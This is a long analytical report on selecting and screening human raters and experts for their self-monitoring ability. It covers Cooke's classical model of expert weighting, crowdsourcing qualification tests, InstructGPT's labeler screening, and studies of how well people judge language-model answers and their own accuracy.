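In his example, 51 people have scores from 1 to 7 that average 4.00. The 12 people the test puts in its upper category average 4.91, and the 12 highest scorers average 6.02. S is therefore 0.91 / 2.02, or 0.45, so the test achieves 45% of the gain that perfect selection would bring.

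The method requires performance units that mean the same everywhere on the scale, and Brogden considers counts of errors or objects produced suitable. A rating organisation could therefore use the number of wrong answers each person marked "sure", which it also wants to reduce. That number reflects accuracy as well as self-monitoring, so a trial would show whether the M-ratio improves on accuracy alone.

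The trial would have to be large. If the true correlation is 0.22, a trial of 100 people would typically give a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.40, which is too wide to tell a useful test from a nearly worthless one. An 80% chance of detecting the correlation would require about 160 people, and more if each person did only a little target work, because the measure of their performance on it would then be noisy too.

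## Screening with test questions: expert panels and paid annotators

The selection formulas predict a gain using correlations that an organiser has to assume. Risk analysts and researchers who hire online workers have tested selection directly. They scored people on questions with known answers, chose or weighted them by their scores, and compared the results with those of an unselected group. Most scored people on accuracy or agreement. A few scored them on whether they know how much they know, which is closer to metacognitive ability.

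### Weighting a panel of experts

Some decisions depend on quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as the hazard from a volcano or the share of food poisoning caused by a particular germ. An analyst can ask a panel of experts to estimate them, but must decide how much weight to give each expert. The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed a method for this in 1988, now known as the classical model. It relies on seed questions, whose answers the experts do not know but the analyst knows or will soon know.

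*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyses 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015 for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Panels of 4 to 21 experts each answered 7 to 17 seed questions, then the questions the client wanted answered. The seed questions came from the experts' own field, so a panel on invasive fish answered seed questions about fish.

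The experts state a range instead of a single answer. In a common version, each gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These quantiles divide the possible values into four regions, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the regions at about those rates. The *calibration score* tests whether they do:

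calibration score = chance that χ² exceeds 2 × N × Σ s ln(s / p)

Here N is the number of seed questions, p is the probability the expert gave to a region, and s is the share of true values that fell into it. The sum runs over the four regions, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, the usual choice for comparing four observed shares with four expected ones. The score is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance. Dentakos's calibration index also compares stated confidence with results, but it is not a p-value.

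Anyone can score well by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges:

information score = Σ p ln(p / r)

For each region, r is the share of the plausible range that the region covers. The analyst usually sets the plausible range as the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, plus a 10% margin. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

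Suppose three experts, Farah, Gil and Hana, answer ten seed questions whose true values could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Each expert uses one width for all ten ranges. The third column shows how many true values fell below the expert's range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it.

| Expert | Typical 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | True values per region | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
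|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 20, 50, 80 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 56% |
| Gil | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 42% |
| Hana | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |

For Gil, the sum in the calibration formula is 0.311, which gives a χ² of 6.2, and a value that high has a 10% chance of arising by luck. Hana's information score is about eight times Farah's, but her calibration score is several hundred times lower, so she has almost no influence. Calibration typically outweighs information in this way because calibration scores commonly vary by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores vary much less. The full model also gives no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score, which is chosen to give the combined panel the best result.

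Ten questions are few for this purpose. If Gil's range had contained the true answer on one of the four questions he missed, his calibration score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.10, and his weight 69% instead of 42%. Colson and Cooke found that removing a single seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

The analyst combines the experts' judgments by averaging the probabilities they give to each possible value, using each expert's weight. Some analysts average the quantiles instead, which is easier but makes the combined distribution overconfident. In 18 of the 33 studies, the true answers were inconsistent with the averaged quantiles at the 5% level.

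### What the calibration score rewards

An expert does well on both scores if she gives narrow ranges on the questions she knows about and wide ones on the rest. That is close to the metacognitive sensitivity a screener looks for. But the calibration score, like Dentakos's index, does not measure this sensitivity question by question, so Farah scores well on calibration with ranges that are all equally wide.

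Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weighting gives experts an incentive to report their beliefs honestly on each individual question. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that rewarding single answers is a different goal from building an accurate panel, and illustrated the difference with two imaginary weather forecasters. Each gives a chance of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten values from 5% to 95% on 100 days. For the first forecaster, rain falls exactly as often as she predicts, on 5 of the 100 days she rates at 5%, on 15 of those she rates at 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days she rates below 50% and always rains on days she rates above 50%.

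The quadratic score, a common rule that grades each forecast separately, gives the second forecaster 0.835 and the first 0.665. Cooke thinks the first should score higher, because the second's percentages are wildly inaccurate. He is right for an insurer who sets prices by the stated percentages. But if the forecasters could say only "rain" or "dry", the first would be right on 75% of days and the second on all of them. A rating organisation usually needs the answer more than the percentage, so it would do better to hire the second.

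One version of the model does use an expert's confidence on each question. With *item weights*, an expert counts for more on questions where her range is narrow and for less where it is wide. In Colson and Cooke's figures for the 33 studies, item weights produced a better combined score than fixed weights in 14, the same score in 13 and a worse one in 6. This suggests that experts' confidence is often some indication of which questions they know. But the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, and Colson and Cooke leave a test on separate questions to future research.

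### The dispute over new questions

On the same questions that were used to set the weights, the classical model's weighted panels beat equally weighted panels in 32 of the 33 studies, and their combined score was on average 3.4 times as high (geometric mean). But weights fitted to ten questions will tend to do well on those ten, whether or not they favor the better experts.

The best check would be to wait for the true answers to the client's questions, but most of those answers will never be observed. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test the panel on the rest. Clemen held back one question at a time. The weighted panel did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance.

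Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but objected to the method. Colson and Cooke explain the objection with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally badly, so each gets half the weight and the panel's chance of heads is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's estimate, so he gets 80% of the weight and the panel's chance of heads rises to 0.68. The panel then gives the removed tail a probability of only 0.32. The same happens whichever toss the analyst removes, so over all ten tosses the weighted panel's likelihood is about 1% of that of an equally weighted panel.

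The effect is real, but the example depends on an even split. Suppose instead that someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the analyst removes one toss and uses the other to predict it. The weighted panel gives the removed toss a probability of 0.68 if the two match and 0.32 if they differ. Each happens half the time, just as it would with a fresh toss. Removing one question at a time is therefore not biased against weighting in this simple case, although it can be very misleading for a particular set of results. The classical model's scoring is more complicated than this example, so the size of any bias in real panels is uncertain.

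Cooke ran a different test, splitting the seed questions in half and using each half to set the weights tested on the other. Thirteen studies had enough questions for this, which gave 26 comparisons, and the weighted panel won 20. The probability of 20 or more wins by chance is about 0.005, not the 0.0012 he reports, which is the probability of 21 or more. This calculation also treats the comparisons as independent, although the two within each study share the same experts. Weighting won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and won one in the other two, which is still reasonable evidence in its favour.

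Lin and Cheng repeated the test of removing one question at a time on more studies. They found a significant advantage for weighting with 28 studies and none with 40, though some of their figures differ from those of the standard software. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) then tried every division of the seed questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in that team's program and applied it to the 33 newer studies. Their main test averages over every division that uses 80% of the questions to set the weights and 20% to test them.

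| Test | How it divides the seed questions | Comparisons | Won by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | Removes one at a time | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Cooke | Two halves | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible division | 62 | 45 (73%) |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 33 | 26 (79%) |

Weighting did better most of the time in all four tests, and the larger ones make luck an unlikely explanation. Clemen's 64% is lower than the others, but with only 14 studies it is compatible with a true rate of 75%. Cooke took part in two of the tests, and all four draw on studies that used his method, so it would be useful for a team with no stake in the model to repeat them.

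The weighted panel's advantage is smaller than it first looks. In the 80% test, its combined score was on average 1.44 times that of the equal-weight panel, compared with 3.4 times on the original questions. This advantage came entirely from narrower ranges, as the weighted panels had about twice the information score of the equal-weight panels but only about 75% of their calibration score.

Some of that narrowing is automatic. The combined judgments of ten experts who disagree cover a wide range, and giving most of the weight to any one or two of them shrinks it. Picking experts at random would also do this, but it would usually reduce calibration more, since Colson and Cooke report in another paper on the same studies that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The weighted panels lost only a modest amount of calibration, which suggests that the scores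 help to avoid the worst experts. A comparison with randomly chosen experts would show how much of the advantage comes from how the experts are selected.

Weighting helped more when the panel contained at least one good expert. The advantage on held-back questions averaged 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05 and 1.14 when it was below. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made no detectable difference. However, most panels had about ten seed questions, so the studies provide little evidence about the effect of using a hundred.

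The experts' medians may improve too. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth in 74% of their 75 million held-back predictions, but these predictions are far from independent because they reuse the same experts and seed questions in different combinations. Cooke had reported an experiment from the 1990s that found no significant difference in the accuracy of the medians.

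Selection was much stricter in the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a five-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Its organisers started with more than 3,000 ordinary citizens, picked about 2% of them, the "superforecasters", for their record on questions about current events, and then gave them more questions of the same kind.

Every test of the classical model compares one set of seed questions with another from the same study, and Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, describes seed questions as coming from the experts' field. The results are evidence that an expert's score on some questions in a field predicts performance on others in that field. They do not test whether an expert who states accurate ranges for fish populations would also do so for pollution. Even within a field, a seed question has an answer that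 someone can look up or measure soon, while the client's question may concern events decades away. Experts may be worse judges of their own uncertainty about such events.

### Workers who estimate their own scores

Online platforms pay workers a few cents for tasks such as labelling a picture, and usually screen them with a short qualification task. Gadiraju (2017), in *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*, tested whether adding a question about self-knowledge improves this screening. Workers on the platform CrowdFlower first answered sets of 15 reasoning questions at eight school grades of difficulty, with 250 workers for each grade, and then estimated their own scores.

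The lowest-scoring quarter overestimated themselves by 30 percentile points on average, while the highest-scoring quarter underestimated themselves by about 4. Sorting workers by score creates part of this difference, because some workers end up in the bottom quarter through bad luck on a 15-question test, and an estimate that was reasonable for their ability then looks inflated.

Gadiraju then used self-estimates to screen workers for a task that involved labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. First, 300 workers labelled five test tweets and answered the question "How many questions do you think you answered correctly?" They passed if they had at least four right and their estimate was within one of their real score. Of the 110 who had at least four right, 70 also had a close enough estimate, and 50 of those did the main task of 30 tweets. A comparison group of 50 workers only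 needed at least four right on the test.

| Screen | Average score on the test | Average accuracy on the 30 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five right | 4.3 | 78% |
| Four of five right and an accurate self-estimate | 4.4 | 94% |

Two features of the design make it doubtful that the self-estimate produced the large difference between the groups after the test, even though their nearly equal test scores suggest it did.

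Among workers with four or five right answers, the rule could turn away only those who underestimated themselves by two or more, because nobody could claim more than five. A worker in this group who always said "five" would pass. The rule therefore filters mostly on confidence level, which the M-ratio is meant to exclude.

The rule may still have been a useful filter. A worker who guesses on five questions with three possible labels should expect to get one or two right. If she happens to get four, her honest estimate will be too low, and the rule will catch her because she knows she guessed. That is a real form of self-knowledge, but a longer test would catch the same people without asking them to estimate their scores.

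The other problem is that the two groups joined the main task differently. Workers in the self-estimate group were emailed and had about a week to return, and 20 of the 70 never did. The comparison group went straight on to the main task. Workers who come back for a few cents are probably more diligent. Gadiraju acknowledges this but argues that the number of workers and the large effect make it harmless. A large effect doesn't rule out this explanation, because the difference in diligence could also be large.

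The spread of the scores suggests that a minority of careless workers could explain most of the difference between the groups. The self-estimate group averaged 28 of 30 tweets correct with a standard deviation of 1.8, and the comparison group averaged 23.6 with a standard deviation of 6.2. If a fifth of the comparison group had answered almost at random and got 11 right, while the rest got about 27, the average would be 23.6 and the standard deviation about 6.3. Making people wait a week might have removed the careless workers without any self-estimate.

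In a second trial of the method, on checking images, the improvement was nearly 6%. This is a more realistic guide than the gain of about 15 points for tweets, though both trials tested raters on the same kind of work they did later.

The reasoning study also provides a rare comparison of different kinds of work. After the reasoning questions, workers tagged two pictures, one of the solar system and one of a car engine. Gadiraju counted a tag as reliable if at least ten workers had used it. Across the eight grades, the top quarter on reasoning produced about 19 different reliable tags on average, and the bottom quarter about 4. So accuracy on one task predicted output on a very different one. But everyone did both tasks in one sitting, so effort could explain part of the link, and good English would help with both.

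### Agreement without correctness

Much rating work has no agreed right answer, so organisers often judge raters by how much they agree with one another. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) built a screen for people who judge computer-written summaries of articles. They recruited 200 experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, all with an approval rate of at least 99%.

In the qualification task, workers read three articles, each with a summary. They said whether each summary was understandable, free of repetition, grammatical, coherent, faithful to the article and focused on its main points, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. The task also included a check that workers were reading the instructions, which 62 failed. Only 26 workers passed the check and made no more than one mistake.

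The researchers invited those 26 to rate 40 more summaries for how well they captured the main points, and kept the 12 who finished. Nobody scored the ratings, so this stage selected for persistence. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker kept.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the 12 workers on a different task with the same sort of material. For each of 30 sets, workers compared four summaries with a reference summary and rated from 1 to 5 how much of each summary's information appeared in the reference, and how much of the reference's appeared in the summary. Eight of the 12 finished within a week. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to 276 unscreened workers and to eight from CloudResearch, a service that vets its workers. They also tried filtering the unscreened workers afterwards, using a statistical program that estimates each person's competence from the pattern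 of agreement among workers.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement within a group, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. To measure correctness, the researchers correlated each group's median ratings with experts' ratings on 50 random questions.

| Workers | Agreement with one another (alpha) | Correlation with experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Screened before the task | 0.53 | 0.03 (−0.61 to 0.65) |
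| Vetted by CloudResearch | 0.51 | 0.08 (−0.58 to 0.67) |
| Filtered after the task | 0.38 | 0.10 (−0.56 to 0.69) |
| Unscreened | 0.08 | not reported |

Agreement was much higher among the screened workers. Some of the difference may come from practice, because the eight screened workers did all 30 sets and the unscreened ones did about two each. But the CloudResearch workers reached almost the same agreement without taking the researchers' qualification task, so careful workers seem to agree on this task however researchers find them.

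Agreement does not guarantee correctness. Two raters who both judge a summary by how many words it shares with the reference will agree almost perfectly, but both will be wrong whenever a summary uses the same words to make a different claim. The correlations with experts are close to zero for every group, but the intervals are wide because there are only about ten pairs of scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how closely the workers match the experts.

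The experts' judgments were not just noise, since the experts agreed with one another about as much as the screened workers did (0.52), and GPT-4, then a leading language model, correlated with them at 0.83 (0.41 to 0.96). A rater could have predicted much of what the experts thought from the text. That makes it more plausible that the screened workers shared a habit the experts lacked, but confirming this would take a study with more questions. The researchers recommend adding a check on correctness to the screen.

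Workers who agreed with experts on the qualification task did not necessarily agree with them later, even though both tasks concerned summaries. The researchers never asked workers how confident they were, so the study cannot show whether workers knew which of their ratings were doubtful.

### Reputation across kinds of job

A freelancer's record on an online labour market is like the results of a repeated test graded by her employers. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, studied whether that record carries over between types of job, such as writing and programming. Most platforms show a single average rating, which treats all past work as equally relevant.

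Their models instead estimate a separate hidden quality for each worker in each job category, using her ratings in every category and the histories of similar workers. Ratings in one category can inform the prediction for another, but only to the extent that the data show the two are correlated. Using more than a million completed jobs on the platform oDesk, they found that these models predicted later ratings up to 25% more accurately than simple averages of past feedback. They recommend tailoring the reputation score shown for a worker to the job she applies for.

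The result fits the other evidence on transfer, since a freelancer's record in one category is useful in another but should count for less. It is based on employers' satisfaction, which covers punctuality and manners as well as accuracy. Employers also rarely know whether a freelancer was sure of the parts she got wrong.

### How OpenAI screened its labelers

Developers of language models also hire people to judge the models' answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes how the company chose about 40 contractors, recruited through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates also wrote answers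 to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI aimed for at least 75% agreement and an average grade of 6, but used its judgment in the final choice.

The test measures labelers' agreement with the employer on material similar to the later work. OpenAI also used labelers from the same suppliers who had not taken the test. When ranking model answers, the screened labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time and the unscreened ones 77%. OpenAI did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that the screen made labelers more consistent.

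Candidates also told OpenAI for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The company used these answers to build a team that covered many subjects. It did not compare the answers with how well each person judged those subjects, so it could not learn who had assessed their own competence accurately.

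## From qualification items to unfamiliar technical AI outputs

An organisation that screens raters on questions with known answers may later ask them to judge a language model's answers on subjects they have never studied, such as tax law, protein folding or compiler design. No published study seems to have measured the same raters' self-monitoring on both kinds of material. The nearest designs are narrower. *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making* is a plan to analyse data from 117 medical students and doctors who made 150 diagnoses from CT scans and rated their confidence, once without help and twice with an AI's. The analysis will test whether people whose confidence was more accurate without the AI made better decisions with it. The sample gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26. Because every diagnosis concerns CT scans, a positive result would show that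 the ability carries over to working with an AI, but not that it carries over to a new subject. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, present strategies for identifying well-calibrated people before they make decisions with an AI, but calibration depends heavily on confidence level.

Relying on a qualification score for unfamiliar AI output is therefore an inference, and it needs four things to be true:

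1. The ability to monitor oneself carries over between subjects.
2. The qualification score measures that ability and not mainly luck.
3. The cues that showed a rater which of her test answers were doubtful also point to errors in AI-written text.
4. She knows enough about the new subject to notice when something is wrong.

The correlation of 0.22 used in the selection example comes from tasks that the participants could do, most of which needed no special training. In the study by Lund and colleagues, the correlation was lowest for the nutrition and economics questions, where knowledge of the subject mattered most. If the cues or knowledge that raters rely on fail for AI output, the correlation for that material will be lower still.

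The qualification test may also ask for a different judgment than reviewing AI outputs does. On a trivia question, a candidate answers and rates her confidence in her own answer. When she reviews an AI's answer, she judges something she did not write. If she says that the answer is 70% likely to be right, she is doing the task itself, and metacognition comes in only when she says how sure she is of that verdict. Much of the research on AI measures people's verdicts on the answers, so it mainly shows how well they spot a model's errors. That ability limits how informative their confidence in their verdicts can be.

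### Fluency, length and confident tone

Ease of reading was a useful cue for Dora on cooking but not on polished insurance passages. It is likely to fail on AI text too, because a language model writes smoothly about everything. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent AI answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially among novices.

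*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of 301 people saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were either multiple-choice items in subjects such as high-school physics and world history or short trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

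The researchers scored the ratings with the area under the curve (AUC), which compares right and wrong answers in pairs, as AUROC2 does. Guessing scores 0.5. The table compares the AUC of people who read the models' ordinary explanations with the AUC of the models' own confidence. The researchers took that confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers and did not show it to participants.

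| Questions | Model | People's ratings (AUC) | Model's confidence (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice | PaLM2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Trivia | GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.78 |

An AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32. A rater with that d′ would be right about 56% of the time if half the answers were wrong. If she had Ana's M-ratio and were sure of 56% of her right verdicts, she would still be sure of about 50% of her wrong ones.

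The figures for people may be slightly too low, because the paper's formula gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer get the same rating, and people often repeat round numbers. These models are also several generations old. Newer ones make fewer errors on such questions, and the remaining errors are probably harder for a layperson to find.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each opening came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons. People trusted the more confident wording more. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. But longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and the evidence favoured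 no difference by about four to one.

A rater who passed a test made of short questions could therefore encounter a cue on the job, the length of an output, that was absent from the test and has nothing to do with correctness. How much this harms screening depends on whether length misleads some raters much more than others, which Steyvers and colleagues did not measure. If it misleads everyone equally, raters will keep their rank order, although their confidence will be less useful. If the effect varies widely, the order will change, and the test will have picked some of the wrong people.

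Reading AI text may also change how confident raters are in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 300 people wrote plans for events, and a randomly chosen group received advice from a generative AI. The advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. A rater who says she is sure might therefore be right less often on AI-assisted work than on the test, even if she can still tell her right answers from her wrong ones equally well.

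People can use an informative cue when the AI provides one. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that words its explanations according to its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings people gave when the wording matched that confidence. This raised the AUC of people's ratings. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made decisions with advice from an AI that was right 66% of the time. After seeing the advice, people were right 67% of the time when the AI's stated confidence was unrelated to its correctness, and 78% of the time when its confidence almost perfectly separated right advice from wrong advice.

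Real models fall well short of that. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that models' confidence typically separates right from wrong factual answers with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to withhold more than half of its right ones. The models still do better than the people in Steyvers's experiments. For short factual answers, a model's confidence might therefore be a better guide than a lay rater's to which outputs an organisation should double-check, provided the organisation can get the model's internal probabilities.

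### The Kruger–Dunning argument and its critics

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that people who are bad at something are also bad at noticing it. Spotting a flaw in a legal argument takes much the same knowledge as making a sound one, so a person without that knowledge both makes the mistake and misses it. The evidence usually comes from giving people a test, asking them to estimate their scores, and sorting them into quarters by their real scores. The bottom quarter overestimates its scores by a lot, while the top quarter's estimates are about right or slightly low.

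If the argument is correct, a qualification task in one domain may not show how well a rater can judge her own accuracy in another. She might do this very well in biology, where she knows what a mistake looks like, but poorly in law, without noticing the difference.

Critics answer that the pattern may be a statistical artefact, because scores on a short test are partly luck. On a 20-question test with an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.6, luck on individual questions would account for about 35% of the variance in scores. The table shows what the comparison of quarters would find on this test if everyone knew their own ability perfectly and estimated the score they would get on average over many such tests.

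| Group | Average score | Average self-estimate | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 5.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 too high |
| Top quarter | 14.6 | 13.0 | 1.6 too low |

As among Gadiraju's workers, the bottom quarter includes many people who had bad luck. Regression to the mean therefore produces the Kruger–Dunning pattern here even among people with perfect self-knowledge. If everyone also overestimates by two or three points, the bottom quarter appears to overestimate greatly, while the top quarter appears accurate.

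Defenders point to large replications, including one by Jansen and colleagues (2021) with 3,543 people who solved logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). A large sample doesn't answer the objection, since regression to the mean occurs in samples of any size. A better reply is to model luck explicitly. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, did this with Jansen's data. In their model, each person has an underlying skill θ, and

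expected share correct = Φ(θ)

expected self-estimate = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, b is a bias that the whole group shares, and σ is how weakly self-estimates follow skill. If σ is 1, a person who is more skilled by some amount rates herself higher by the same amount on the model's scale. For Jansen's participants, σ was 1.78 (1.69 to 1.88), so their self-estimates reflected only a little over half of the differences in skill. The model allows for luck on individual questions, so luck alone does not explain the pattern.

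This supports a weaker claim than Kruger and Dunning's. One value of σ describes the whole group, and it would be above 1 if skilled and unskilled people were equally vague about their ability and all guessed towards the middle. The bottom quarter would then misjudge their ability the most because they are furthest from the middle, not because they have less insight than everyone else.

The screener's problem remains however this dispute ends, because even a rater with high metacognitive efficiency can't reliably tell which of their verdicts are correct in an unfamiliar field if they can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones there. The table shows Ana's case again, assuming she is right on 55% of her verdicts outside her field, where guessing would give 50%. As before, the organisation accepts every verdict she is sure of and sends the rest to a second person.

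| Ana's situation | Right | "Sure" overall | Wrong verdicts accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her field, M-ratio 0.80 | 75% | 50% | 75 |
| Outside it, equally confident, M-ratio 0.80 | 55% | 50% | 213 |
| Outside it, equally confident, M-ratio 1.00 | 55% | 50% | 210 |
| Outside it, much less confident, M-ratio 0.80 | 55% | 10% | 39 |

Outside her field, raising the rater's metacognitive efficiency to that of an ideal rater would prevent three errors per 1,000 items. Recognising that she cannot judge the material, and marking nearly everything "unsure", would prevent 174. The second person would then have to check 90% of the items, which is appropriate for such material.

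A general habit of confidence works against this, since a rater who is more confident than others in biology will probably be more confident than others in law. Knowing one's own limits is also not enough. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study expected to get only about 30% to 45% of similar questions right, depending on the topic, but they consistently overestimated the AI's accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on those questions.

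### Self-assessment with a chatbot

Fernandes and colleagues also studied how well people judge their own work when they use an AI. In their first study, 246 people solved 20 of the LSAT problems with ChatGPT open beside the questions. They had to send it at least one message per problem and rated their confidence after each answer on a 100-step scale. In the second, 245 people worked with ChatGPT and 207 without, and the researchers promised participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores.

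| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average self-estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Using ChatGPT raised people's scores, though they still scored slightly below ChatGPT working alone (13.65). The bonus did not make their self-estimates accurate. People without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by as many points as people with it, so the second study gives little reason to attribute the size of the error to the AI.

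Using ChatGPT seems to have changed who misjudged their own performance. In the first study, σ was 1.01 for people using ChatGPT, so the model no longer showed a Kruger–Dunning pattern, and everyone was too optimistic by a similar amount. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports the same uniform bias in the second study. A simple comparison in that study still found that the bottom quarter of ChatGPT users overestimated themselves more than the top quarter, but regression to the mean could cause that. It is also hard to rank people by skill when ChatGPT supplies many of the answers. In the first study, 59% of participants relied heavily on the chatbot, copying in the questions without examining its answers.

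The item-by-item ratings matter more to a screener. In the first study, people's confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, and the AUC was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 people, the AUC was no better than chance. Fernandes and colleagues treat those 36 as people whose confidence fails to track their accuracy, but luck could also explain their scores. With 13 right answers and seven wrong ones, the AUCs of people with identical ability would have a spread of about 0.13 from luck alone, and the observed spread was 0.11. Twenty problems were too few to show that any participant judged the accuracy of her answers better than another.

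People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.21), and their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better (r = −0.10, not significant). An organisation that prefers candidates who know a lot about AI should not expect them to be better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

### Deciding what to hand over

Raters often choose between judging an item themselves and passing it on. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, studied this choice by having Mechanical Turk workers sort 100 photographs, choosing one of ten categories for each, such as breeds of dog. An image-recognition program was right on 77 of the 100. Some workers could hand any picture to the program, whose overall accuracy they knew. In another condition, the program handed pictures to people whenever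 its confidence was below 71.7%, the average human accuracy.

| Who does the work | Right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People, who may hand pictures to the program | 74% |
| Program alone | 77% |
| Program, which may hand pictures to people | 87% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people who could not. The program delegated well enough to improve with almost every human partner, and it came close to the 90% that a perfect division of the work would have reached.

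In a second experiment to find the reason, 453 people rated their certainty from 1 to 4 on each picture. One group received advice to delegate whenever they were not fully certain, and for another group these pictures were delegated automatically. Both groups delegated about a third of the pictures instead of 13%, but accuracy rose only from 75% to 77% with the advice and 78% with the automatic rule, about the same as the program alone. Reluctance to use the AI was therefore not the main problem.

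Fügener and colleagues blame people's poor metaknowledge, their ability to know what they know. Certainty rose steeply as pictures got easier among those that at least 70% of people could classify, but it was almost flat among harder ones. Their regression predicts an average certainty of 2.7 for a picture that 10% of people got right and 2.9 for one that 65% got right.

But people's certainty was informative. In the group without advice, they were right on 43% of the pictures they kept for themselves and rated 1, 52% of those rated 2, 68% of those rated 3 and 87% of those rated 4. They could tell easy pictures from hard ones, though not hard pictures from very hard ones. Delegation probably failed to beat the program partly because the program also got many of the pictures people were sure of right. A rater's confidence can be informative and still add little when the AI is usually right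 on the same items.

In this experiment, people's certainty stopped following difficulty on hard items, and nearly every item is hard for a rater outside her field. The comparison is loose because the experiment used pictures of animals rather than technical documents. Telling people after each picture whether they and the program had been right did not change how often they delegated or how well their certainty followed difficulty, so brief feedback after a qualification task may not fix the problem either.

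*Knowing (not) to know* reports a more hopeful result from two experiments that paid experts for accuracy. The experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Those who had first seen explanations of the AI's actual prediction logic judged their own accuracy better, and they delegated more often and more effectively. In Steyvers's experiments, a model instead wrote a justification for an answer it had already chosen, which may be why its explanations mostly raised trust.

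### A better qualification task

Current screens already avoid some of these problems by using criteria close to the actual rating task. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used human ratings of how certain a model's statements sounded. In each language, 15 people rated 15 such statements. The researchers kept the six whose ratings agreed best with their own, then chose three of those based on how long they took. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 contractors judged documents in subjects in which each had at least a bachelor's degree. Another team could exclude people for failed attention checks or low agreement with others. These selection methods did not test whether people knew which of their ratings were doubtful.

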